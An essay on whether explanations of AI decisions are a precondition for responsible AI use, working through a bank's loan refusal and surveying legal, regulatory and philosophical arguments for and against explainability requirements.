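# Are explanations of AI decisions a precondition for responsible AI research and deployment?

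## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what the precondition claim says

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and tests methods for explaining AI systems. An explanation is an account of why an AI system gave one output rather than another, in a form its recipient can use. Banks, hospitals, courts and schools have adopted AI systems whose outputs even the developers often cannot explain. Many researchers, companies and lawmakers have concluded that nobody can responsibly develop or use an AI system unless someone can explain its decisions. This is the precondition claim. Its critics answer that good test results are enough, and that the available explanations are often wrong or serve the interests of whoever gives them.

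*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) traces explainable AI back to expert systems, programs that developers built from if-then rules supplied by specialists. Such a program could list the rules it had applied, and a user who disagreed could point to the rule at fault. Machine learning removed this ability, because the developer supplies examples and an algorithm finds the patterns in them. The loss became serious with deep learning, which passes data through many layers of calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that by then learned models were entering medicine, criminal justice and finance, and that few of the people calling for "interpretable" models could say what they meant by the word. Public funding followed, notably through the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

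Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then raised the same difficulty for text, where a credit model had returned only one number about one person. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of a language model that summarizes a long legal document accurately, though it remains unclear which passages it treated as relevant and what legal knowledge it drew on. The post adds that a small change in the input can change the output a great deal, so an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next.

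### One refusal, four questions

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. The model gives one applicant a poor score and the bank refuses her the loan. The applicant, the loan officer who handles her case, the team that built the model, and a regulator all ask why.

The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom the bank decides. In a similar case described by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a refused customer wants to know the main reasons and what he could change to succeed next time. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) add in *Interpretable to Whom?* that a decision subject may prefer to contest the decision. An explanation that helps somebody else can be useless to the applicant. In an example from *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a study of loan denials,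 the explanation is that the bank refused person A because her profile resembled that of person B, whom it had also refused. An AI scientist can use that explanation to check the model, but A learns nothing she can act on. The factors that people in the study found comprehensible were concrete, such as a limited credit history, an unstable job, low income or existing debt.

The loan officer, who must decide whether to accept the score, does benefit from comparison with other customers. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), on IBM's software toolkit of that name, describes a demonstration in which the officer sees earlier customers who resemble the applicant, and whether they repaid. The model team has little interest in the individual applicant. To improve the model, they need to see how it behaves over many cases and where it is more and less confident.

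The regulator also looks at the whole, but to check whether the bank complies with the law. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, describes financial supervisors' concerns about models that firms cannot explain. Such models may discriminate, or repeatedly underprice risk and eventually damage the firm, without anyone detecting the problem.

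These wants can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear an applicant who understands the system well enough to game it. This fear has some basis, since Lipton describes how a borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises her rating without making her more able to repay. A bank can therefore have a genuine reason to tell the applicant less than it tells the regulator.

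Arya's team and Tomsett's both invented their scenarios, so their lists are more useful for deciding what to ask than as evidence about borrowers. But people who supervise real lenders have reached much the same view. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, argue that no single way of explaining a complex model will suit everyone with a stake in it. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to vary the level of detail for staff, affected people and auditors, and to give particular thought to children and vulnerable groups. Whether the bank's model "is explainable" therefore depends on who needs the explanation and what they need it for.

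### Terms that writers swap for one another

Much of the argument about explanation is needlessly unclear because people use the terms loosely. Arya and colleagues say that they use "explainable" and "interpretable" fairly interchangeably. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) complain about this habit in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, but after publication they had to add a note admitting that they had presented a well-known definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability. The table gives one workable set of meanings.

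| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of why the system gave one output rather than another, in a form its recipient can use | "Your existing debt and short credit history produced the low score" |
| Interpretability | The property of a model simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches its output | The model is a short scorecard, and the loan officer can redo the sum by hand |
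| Transparency | Openness about the system's workings, its structure and its training data | The bank hands the regulator the code, the model and a description of the data |
| Audit | An examination of the system's records and behaviour by someone whose task is to check it | An examiner submits test applications that differ in one respect and compares the scores |
| Justification | Reasons why a decision is right or acceptable | "Our policy is not to lend to people with this much debt" |

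A bank can supply some of these without the others. Transparency without explanation is common. In its 2018 report *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence pointed out that access to source code will not necessarily reveal why a system made a particular decision, because the code contains neither the data used for that decision nor a record of how the system processed it. Audits can also proceed without explanation. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, told the committee that where a system is inherently opaque, auditors could look for bias during or after its operation. But according to Tomsett and colleagues, an investigator who reopens an old case needs either a stored record or a system that still responds as it did at the time, and a continually updated model may not.

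The distinction between explanation and justification causes the most trouble, because the two can sound identical. Lipton cites university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have shown that officers credit decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real reason is often racial or gender discrimination. In those cases, the officers' justification is false as an explanation. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) notes that an AI system can likewise output justifications without making its internal procedures clear to anyone. A true explanation can also make a refusal harder to justify, as it would if the bank's model relied on the applicant's postcode and postcode in that city tracked ethnicity.

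People can explain an interpretable model's decision by reading the model itself. Other models need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, for instance by estimating how much each input contributed or by stating what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Lipton notes that people also explain their own decisions after the fact, and that the process they use to decide may be distinct from the one they use to explain.

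Official definitions do not settle these matters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. US agencies define it as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", while the OECD's definition centres on giving the people affected by an outcome information they can easily understand. A bank could meet the US definition with a technical paper but fail the OECD's because its customers could not understand the paper.

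### Why a neural network is opaque when every number in it is readable

A neural network receives the application as a list of numbers (income, debts, years in the current job) and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the score. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the scores fit the repayment records of past customers. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units each and a single output, which is tiny by current standards, has 12,301 weights and constants, and anyone with the file can read them all.

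Reading them does not answer the applicant's question. Sheh and Monteath concede that a printout of every weight and intermediate result is in a sense a true account of the decision, but add that nobody can understand it for all but the most trivial problems. One reason is its length. Lipton's strictest test of transparency, simulatability, is whether a person could take the inputs and the model's numbers and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The other reason is that the parts have no obvious meaning. The word "debt" in a hand-written rule refers to debt, but a unit in the second layer of a network mixes all the inputs in proportions that no designer chose, so a person looking at one of its weights cannot tell which fact about the applicant it concerns. A system is opaque when people can inspect all its calculations, but these are too many and too unlike human concepts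 to show why it gave an output.

Opacity differs from secrecy. If a bank keeps a ten-line scorecard confidential, publishing it would show applicants how they were scored, but publishing a neural network would not help an applicant understand the decision. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A rule that banned neural networks but allowed all linear models would therefore still allow some opaque systems.

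### What there is to explain

Arya and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe the behaviour of the whole model. The applicant wants a local explanation, and the regulator mostly wants a global one. Neither can replace the other, since debt may usually be the most important factor in this model without having been the most important in her case.

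Sheh and Monteath treat a model's training as a further thing to explain, beyond its behaviour, and they think researchers largely forget it. In their example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the important pixels shows what the system responded to in that image, while explaining how training produced the response may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

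An explanation can also describe the human process around the model. People at the bank chose the training data, set the score below which the bank refuses a loan, and decided whether a loan officer may overrule the model. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the employee who deals with the customer often just passes on a decision whose logic more senior staff have set. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) covers the processes and services around AI as well as the decisions themselves. The bank can give this kind of explanation however opaque the model is, because people made these choices and can account for them. If the bank raised its threshold last month and the applicant fell just short, the new threshold explains her refusal better than anything inside the model. But the bank can also easily offer an explanation of its process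 in place of the one she wanted. If she asks which facts counted against her, a description of the approval committee doesn't answer her question.

### The precondition claim in three strengths

The strong form of the precondition claim is that an AI system should not be used if its decisions cannot be explained. The best-known statement of it is in *AI in the UK*, where the House of Lords committee held it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect an individual's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The committee accepted that this might mean delaying particular uses of deep neural networks that could not yet meet the standard. The standard depends on how much a system could affect someone's life, so it excludes a film recommender but presumably covers a loan model. The committee also recognised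 that explanations must vary with the audience, which leaves open who has to find them satisfactory. The OECD guest post is broader, calling for explainability to become a "universal standard", but it too accepts that AI may never be perfectly transparent. People who have thought about specific cases rarely make the strong claim without qualification.

The middle form requires explanation only for some purposes and stakes. Its supporters differ over what should trigger the requirement. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, told the Lords committee that the trigger should be a risk to fundamental rights. Elsewhere, he said, society might tolerate a system that nobody can explain in advance, if the benefits are large and someone compensates the people who lose out. Other witnesses named whole fields, including courts, healthcare, personal loans, autonomous vehicles and weapons.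 The committee took the middle position on technical transparency: it wanted regulators in safety-critical domains to have the power to require more transparent kinds of AI, even if that meant losing some accuracy. Kieser and colleagues call explainability essential to the legitimate use of AI in education, but they argue this mainly for uses such as exams and admissions, and they want lighter rules for everyday learning software.

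Financial regulators' staff also tend to favour the middle form. *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, by authors from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, argues for "sufficient interpretability", which may depend heavily on the use and on who is asking. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more permissive. They would let banks use complex models with limited explainability if these perform better and have adequate safeguards. For calculating the capital a bank must hold, though, they suggest that authorities might restrict such models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the results. The weakness of the middle form is that somebody has to decide how much explainability to require, and each of these proposals sets a different requirement.

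In the weak form, explanation is desirable but never required, which amounts to denying that it is a precondition. Experts from the University of Edinburgh put this view most plainly to the Lords committee, arguing that because decisions made by deep learning are "completely unintelligible", regulators should license critical systems based on standardised tests and disregard the mechanism inside. Timothy Lanfear of the chip maker Nvidia said that people already rely every day on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and that engineers can break them into pieces and test whether they do what is expected. Other witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who can also be impenetrable. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power for transparency that only appeases institutional prejudice against new methods, though he does not take this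 side outright.

The weak form can still be strict. Under the Edinburgh proposal, the bank might have to withdraw a scoring model that failed a test, even if it could explain the model. It could also keep a model that nobody could explain if it passed, and the refused applicant would then have the test results but no reasons. Supporters of the strong form think this wrongs her, however good the results are.

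## Decide what the explanation is for: contesting a decision, answering for it, and legitimate power

An argument that the bank wrongs the refused applicant, however accurate its model, cannot rest on better outcomes. Philosophers have offered several other arguments, based on her ability to contest the decision and plan around it, the bank's ability to answer for it, and the conditions under which anyone may hold this kind of power over other people. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, calls such arguments procedural because they concern how an institution decides and not only how often it decides correctly. They also differ on who should receive the explanation, so a bank that satisfies one of them can fail the others.

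### Contesting a decision and planning around it

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model for evaluating teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position lose what she calls informed self-advocacy. Someone who has it can represent her interests to those who make the rules, adjust her behaviour to the rules to get what she wants, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The argument runs as follows:

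- People who cannot realistically avoid a powerful institution have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, because the institution is neither fair nor legitimate without it.
- Opacity threatens this interest, whether it comes from an algorithm or from an ordinary bureaucracy.
- Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
- Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
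- Therefore people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The argument covers private lenders, because Vredenburgh counts an institution as unavoidable if it distributes goods people need too much to go without. She also defends stricter requirements for lenders than for employers. A lender should give reasons for every refusal, while an employer may owe them only once there is evidence of discrimination, because being refused credit once usually matters more than being rejected by one employer.

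The argument depends mostly on the premise that explanations do better than other information. Vredenburgh tests this premise on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a number of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. No employer explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint, so the evidence was enough for Behm without an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people do not have a lawyer for a father. A layperson who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer took the score to show, or that it is a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. Vredenburgh wants people to have both explanations and free advocates, but her reply supports advocates at least as much as explanations, since a good advocate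 could do for anyone what Behm's father did for him.

The explanation Vredenburgh has in mind gives the rule behind the decision, the main reasons for that rule, and what people in general can do to achieve the result it rewards. The bank might say that it refuses people whose debts are high relative to their income because they default more often, and that paying off debt makes default less likely. It would not have to say how the model processed this particular application. Vredenburgh thinks that fully personal explanations would cost institutions too much, and that knowing the general rule is often enough to expose a mistake. Her example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method,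 people could correct these mistakes without learning how the algorithm had handled their own case.

The Australian rule was simple, though wrong for a whole class of people, but a neural network that scores loan applicants contains no such rule. For such systems, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that its outputs match the original's. She accepts that the simpler rules will be somewhat inaccurate for some systems, and she takes seriously the worry that a misleading explanation gives people an illusion of understanding. Her answer depends on what the institution distributes. If it distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. If it distributes benefits, she allows more abstract explanations, provided they leave everyone equally well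 placed. She counts credit as an entitlement, so her position could forbid the bank's model if nobody could describe its rules even roughly.

*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, denies most versions of the right to an explanation, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh herself accepts that an explanation achieves little alone. An applicant who knows why a bank refused her cannot overturn the refusal without an appeals process, and that process is of little use to applicants who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal. Sometimes it is better to reduce the need for explanations. For example, if the government required banks to use several different scoring models, it would matter less that an applicant could not understand any one of them.

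In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) defends a related argument based on the value of causal explanation. He argues that people have a claim to shape their lives according to their own goals, and that to do so they must know what causes the outcomes that matter to them. An opaque algorithm that decides about loans or jobs keeps that knowledge from them, so it reduces their autonomy even if all its decisions are correct.

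This explains well what is wrong with a correct refusal given without reasons. The applicant cannot sensibly choose between paying off debt, waiting a year and giving up on the house. Knowing who generally repays loans may not help her much either, because she needs to know what would change her own score. The argument is weaker when she cannot change the cause, although an explanation would still save her from working on the wrong thing. A harder problem is that she is planning for her next application. If the bank retrains its model before then, an accurate explanation of last year's refusal may mislead her, and the bank may not yet know what would raise her score under the new model.

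### Answering for a decision

Suppose the loan officer passes on the model's refusal, and it later emerges that the score depended on the applicant's ethnicity. The officer did not know this, and the developers may not have foreseen it. Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn for themselves create a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but nobody has enough control or foresight to be properly held responsible.

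Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations are often the most suitable way to close the responsibility gap. They start from the premise that somebody should be properly responsible for a morally problematic decision, both because this gives people an incentive to decide carefully and because it is a matter of justice towards the person wronged. Often, they argue, the responsible person has to be someone who makes the particular decision after receiving the system's recommendation. But she can be responsible only if she knows enough about what she is doing, which philosophers call the epistemic condition on responsibility. A bare recommendation does not give her this knowledge, so she must also have an explanation of the recommendation available, preferably in the form of reasons.

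In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is considering April, a Black woman, for a management post. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, others can rightly blame him for discrimination. If he rejects her on the advice of a system that ranked her low for the same reasons, he may be responsible for rejecting her application but not for discriminating against her, because he did not know he was doing so.

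Reasons also matter when the human disagrees with the system. Baum and colleagues describe a case where a system gives the best advice its information allows, but its user knows something else that would reverse the verdict if she could combine it with what the system has. Suppose the officer knows that the applicant has just moved to a permanent and better-paid job. If the model marked the applicant down for changing jobs, the officer should correct for that, but if it marked her down for her debts, the calculation may already include the new job. The officer cannot tell from the score alone which reason applied.

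This argument makes the loan officer the recipient of the explanation. A bank could satisfy it completely and still tell the applicant nothing.

The gap may be narrower than the argument requires. People at the bank bought the model, approved it and set the threshold, so there may be too many responsible people rather than too few. Baum and colleagues reply that nobody is indirectly responsible for discrimination that was unforeseeable. They add that if only the developer bears this responsibility, the firms that use the system have little incentive to be careful. Their reply is weaker for lending than it once was, because lenders now know that scoring models can discriminate. A bank that fails to check for discrimination is negligent whether or not its officers see the reasons for the model's scores.

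Existing XAI methods may leave much of the gap open. An article from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, separates culpability (whether somebody did wrong and deserves blame) from moral accountability (why the system made a decision and who played a role in it). An explanation of the score helps show why the system made its decision. It does less to establish blame, which depends on what the officer could have known at the time, and an explanation that the bank generates months later for a complaint comes too late to have informed her. Even with an explanation on her screen, she may learn that debt was the largest factor but not whether the model gave it a reasonable weight. Developers need something different, a way to predict how the model will behave on new cases. No single technique is likely to do all of this, and some parts of the gap may need techniques that nobody has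 developed.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can also direct blame at the wrong target. It adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame responds to the reasons on which somebody acted. A system that appears to give reasons can therefore seem to deserve blame, which obscures the role of the company that built it. The person subject to the decision may be blamed too. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with lower debt, the refusal can seem to have been within her control, although she had no say in the model, the data or the threshold. Developers could exploit both effects.

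The evidence for this is incomplete. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm, and in bail decisions blamed them about as much as human judges, but did so whether or not the algorithms' decisions were explained. The claim that explanations increase the blame is therefore a prediction, though a plausible one for the loan case, where "your existing debt and short credit history produced the low score" may be entirely true but mentions nobody at the bank. Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary. They recommend binding regulation and interpretable models, which they think would emphasise the developers' responsibilities. The bank could also take the simpler step of stating who chose the threshold and who can change it.

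### Legitimate power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, moves the focus away from the applicant and the officer. By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. AI lets fewer people exercise such power over more lives. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the US. By telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, the head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. The argument is:

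- Good results alone do not make power permissible, unless the stakes are overwhelming. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide.
- These conditions fail if members of the political community cannot determine whether the powerful meet them. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
- People can determine it only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.
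- Therefore those who use AI to exercise power owe explanations to the political community.

The publicity requirement is the controversial step. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of it. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter cannot prove that she holds the post, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. One could equally say that she has authority but cannot prove it. He makes a similar leap when he claims that people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals are therefore not equals. Still, people cannot hold the powerful to rules if they cannot tell whether the powerful follow them, and this more modest point is enough for most purposes.

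Lazar is unusually specific about what the powerful should explain. They should state which rules the system applies, and whether anyone altered the rules to suit the software. They should disclose the training data, so that people can object to, for instance, a lender's use of browsing history. They should show whether the system treats similar people alike, and whether a slight change in the data, or an equally accurate alternative model, would have reversed the outcome. They should also trace who made which choices. Much of this concerns the system as a whole, and he accepts that explanations at that level can often meet the publicity requirement. The institution must be able to explain individual decisions when the stakes call for it, but need not routinely explain every one. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow the explanation. Where disclosure would help people game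 the system, he would have the institution explain it to the public's representatives instead, presumably the regulator in a bank's case.

A common reply is that people would prefer an unexplained treatment to an explained one that works less well. Lazar answers that medicine can verify treatments in controlled trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. Lending largely lacks such tests and grounds for trust, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from theirs. Lazar also answers the complaint that humans cannot explain their own decisions either. An official may not know her deepest motives, but her institution can still say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she had the authority to decide.

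Lazar's argument fits governments better than banks. He distinguishes institutions that exercise power in the public's name, such as a welfare agency, from private companies that govern on the public's behalf, as platforms do when they enforce copyright law, and from ordinary companies in a market, which simply act with the public's permission. The bank probably belongs in the last group. Lazar says some demands of authority still apply to that group, but standards of procedural legitimacy may not. Vredenburgh and Vaassen therefore offer more support than Lazar for asking the bank to explain each refusal.

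### Whether published information about the system can do the same work

If the public mainly needs to know about the system, perhaps nobody has to explain what happens inside the model. Buijsman describes two frameworks built on this idea, one by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) and his own from 2024. Under both, an institution states what the system is for, how the developers translated that purpose into a technical target, and how well the system meets it. The institution also publishes error rates and biases, and says how well human oversight and appeals work. Buijsman thinks this information gives people a good basis for protesting against a system as a whole, but that they will still struggle to challenge a single decision without the reasoning behind it.

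In the loan case, the difference depends on what has gone wrong.

| What the bank discloses | A challenge it makes possible | What the applicant still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's goal | "You are selecting for profit, not for ability to repay" | That the goal affected her result |
| The kinds of data it uses | "You should not use postcodes at all" | That her postcode counted against her |
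| Error rates for different groups | "You wrongly refuse more people from my group" | That her own refusal was an error |
| The data it holds about her | "I repaid that loan two years ago" | Why the model refused her, if the data are correct |
| The appeal route | "Please have a person look at this again" | Which point the appeal should address |
| The reasons for her score | "My credit history is short only because I moved here from abroad" | That the model treats other people fairly |

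System-level information supports the challenges that would help the most people, such as an objection to the use of postcodes. It also allows complaints about error rates, which an applicant could not bring if she had only the reasons for her own decision. Some individual mistakes can be corrected without explaining why the model gave a low score. If the bank's records still show a loan that the applicant has repaid, she needs to see the records, and the bank can then correct the entry and run the model again.

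For the newcomer from abroad, by contrast, the data are accurate, the model's goal is acceptable and its error rates are even across groups. But she has ten years of repaid loans in another country, which the bank's data do not cover, so the model has treated a lack of records as a lack of experience. She can challenge that inference only if she knows that her short credit history was the reason for her low score. Otherwise she has to guess which of her circumstances to document. The reasons would also help the officer who hears the appeal, who could then ask about the foreign loans instead of confirming that the data are correct and the score is low.

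### A duty to explain the decision or the model

The bank could also help the newcomer by giving her application to an officer who decides without relying on the score and tells her why. Buijsman describes a health insurer that works in a similar way. Its AI system pays out claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. An employee who rejects a claim can then give their reasons, although nobody can explain the AI system. He mentions a similar arrangement for sepsis, in which the system suggests hypotheses and further tests, and doctors use the test results to explain the final diagnosis.

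The idea that people owe explanations for decisions goes back at least to the philosopher Scott Robbins. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) summarises his view that people do not have to explain a craving for Chinese food but do have to explain hitting someone, because the duty depends on how an action affects others. The arguments in this section mostly support a duty of that kind. Vredenburgh asks for rules and reasons, and Lazar asks for an account of an institution's whole decision process. Neither requires anyone to understand every layer of a network, and both allow that other considerations can sometimes outweigh the duty.

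Moving the decision to a human creates other problems. If the bank's model approves most applicants from one group immediately and sends most applicants from another to an officer, the second group faces delay and a risk of refusal that the first avoids. The officer's reasons for a refusal would not reveal this difference, so the bank would still have to publish how the model sorts people. The officer must also make the decision herself. If she glances at the file and confirms whatever the model implied, her reasons are only a justification, and it would be false to offer them as an explanation of how the decision was made.

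Many lenders would find full human review too expensive and would refuse applicants on a low score alone. The bank then has no separate human decision to explain. It can tell the applicant its threshold and policies, but to say which facts about her led to the refusal, it has to explain how the model processed her application.

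## Decide whether tested reliability is enough

The bank could reply that its model predicts defaults better than its loan officers, and that a simpler, explainable model would wrongly refuse more people. Several philosophers defend this kind of reply. They judge a way of deciding by its results, so an explanation matters to them only if it improves those results. Most of them base their arguments on medical cases, where a less accurate system can lead to more deaths.

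### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Alex John London (2019), whose argument Buijsman examined in 2023, uses these examples to show that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. He adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

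London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. He thinks careful testing is a better guide than theory when people lack that knowledge, so choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

The testing he has in mind requires far more than a high score on the developer's own data. Developers would have to validate a model for one specific task, much as regulators approve a drug only for particular conditions. They would test it on data from varied settings and compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of treatment. Hospitals would then keep auditing it as circumstances changed.

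Buijsman objects that a treatment is not a decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms. A diagnostic model differs from the drug because it assists or replaces her reasoning. He also thinks London's examples of harmful theories support the case for requiring explanations, because they show that people can decide for bad reasons and that it helps to know those reasons.

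This weakens the analogy but does not defeat London's argument. The doctor prescribes lithium because of its track record, and she could cite a model's track record in the same way. But she still could not say which facts about the patient led to the model's diagnosis. The argument is also weaker for the bank than for a hospital, because the bank could test its refusals only by lending to some people it would otherwise refuse, which few banks would want to do.

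### What makes a system reliable

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base the case for testing on a philosophical theory they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. In their example, medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by an AI system because the system is reliable and most of its results have been trustworthy.

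To establish that a system is reliable, they rely on four indicators that Durán and a co-author had developed for computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's solutions with known solutions, and its results with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result depends on the core features of the model or is an accident of how they simplified the problem.
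- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This covers the established methods for designing, coding and running such systems, and how they have worked out.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results, and decide whether to approve them.

Accuracy on a test set is only part of the evidence that a system is reliable. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would still fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Reliability also depends on where a system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system for cancer care, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

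They are less hostile to transparency than people who cite them may assume. They present computational reliabilism as a theory that does not require transparency, but they later add transparency as an indicator of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. They leave open how these two claims fit together. A bank that used their theory to dismiss explanations altogether would go further than they do.

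They do doubt that explanation tools can justify trust by themselves. If a tool produces a heatmap of what mattered to a model, the user needs some reason to believe the heatmap is correct, and checking it with another tool raises the same question about that tool. Buijsman replies that this regress need not start, because some tools correctly report part of a model's behaviour. If a tool reports that the bank would have approved the applicant with £3,000 less debt, anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the figure.

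Durán and Jongsma also deny that a reliable result alone justifies acting on it. Suppose a system detects an increased risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. The doctors therefore have to explain what the options would mean for the baby, even if they cannot explain the algorithm.

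### Whether something else can do the work of reasons

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan considers several purposes for which people ask for explanations and argues that other methods often serve those purposes. Buijsman sets out Krishnan's argument and responds to it.

She begins with the justification problem, which is whether people need an explanation before they can justifiably believe a system's output. Like Durán and Jongsma, she answers that reliability can be enough. Buijsman replies that a system can be reliable in general and still do badly on unusual cases. A model that is right about most salaried borrowers may be wrong about a farmer whose income arrives once a year. Even without an explanation of the model, software can detect that the farmer is unlike the people in the training data. But this does not show whether the model treated his income sensibly, so the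 loan officer does not know whether to accept the score.

Krishnan's answer to the discrimination problem is more convincing. People can find out whether a system discriminates by comparing its results for different groups and looking for bias in the training data, and they can often correct the bias without understanding the model's calculations. Buijsman largely agrees, though he doubts that these methods will catch everything. If a regulator finds that the bank refuses people from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy people from other groups, it has found the problem even if no one can explain the scores.

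The reconciliation problem is how to combine a system's output with human judgement, especially when the two conflict. Krishnan thinks it helps to know which facts the person and the system each used. If the officer and the model reached the same conclusion from different facts, each supports the other. If they used the same facts, their agreement suggests that the officer interpreted them well, but is not fully independent evidence that the conclusion is true.

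That is less useful when they disagree. Suppose both considered the applicant's recent job change, which the officer thinks makes her a safer borrower and the model treats as a risk. Their lists of facts used would be identical. To decide which judgment to trust, the bank needs to know how each interpreted the job change. Buijsman adds that agreement can mislead too, since the officer and the model may share a bias.

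Krishnan concedes that explanations may be needed for some purposes, such as finding causes in scientific research or persuading the public to accept a system.

### What a good test record can miss

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment reduced their risk. Without that treatment, they were at higher risk than other patients. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

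More testing of the usual kind, on new records from hospitals with the same policy, would not have revealed the danger. Asthma would again have predicted survival, and the network would have scored well for relying on it. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because they could read it and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

London argues instead that the network was right about the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose. A hospital should therefore test a model on the decision it will be used for. He also warns that when people can read a model, they may mistake its patterns for causes. Both points are fair, but a trial of the network in deciding who gets intensive care might have exposed the problem only after some patients had gone without that care. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the risk score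 could have objected before the trial began.

A model can also be right for a bad reason without having harmed anyone yet. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may be the best one, but people shouldn't rely on his advice about the next. Tests will expose his bad reason only if they include enough positions where the balanced move is a bad one.

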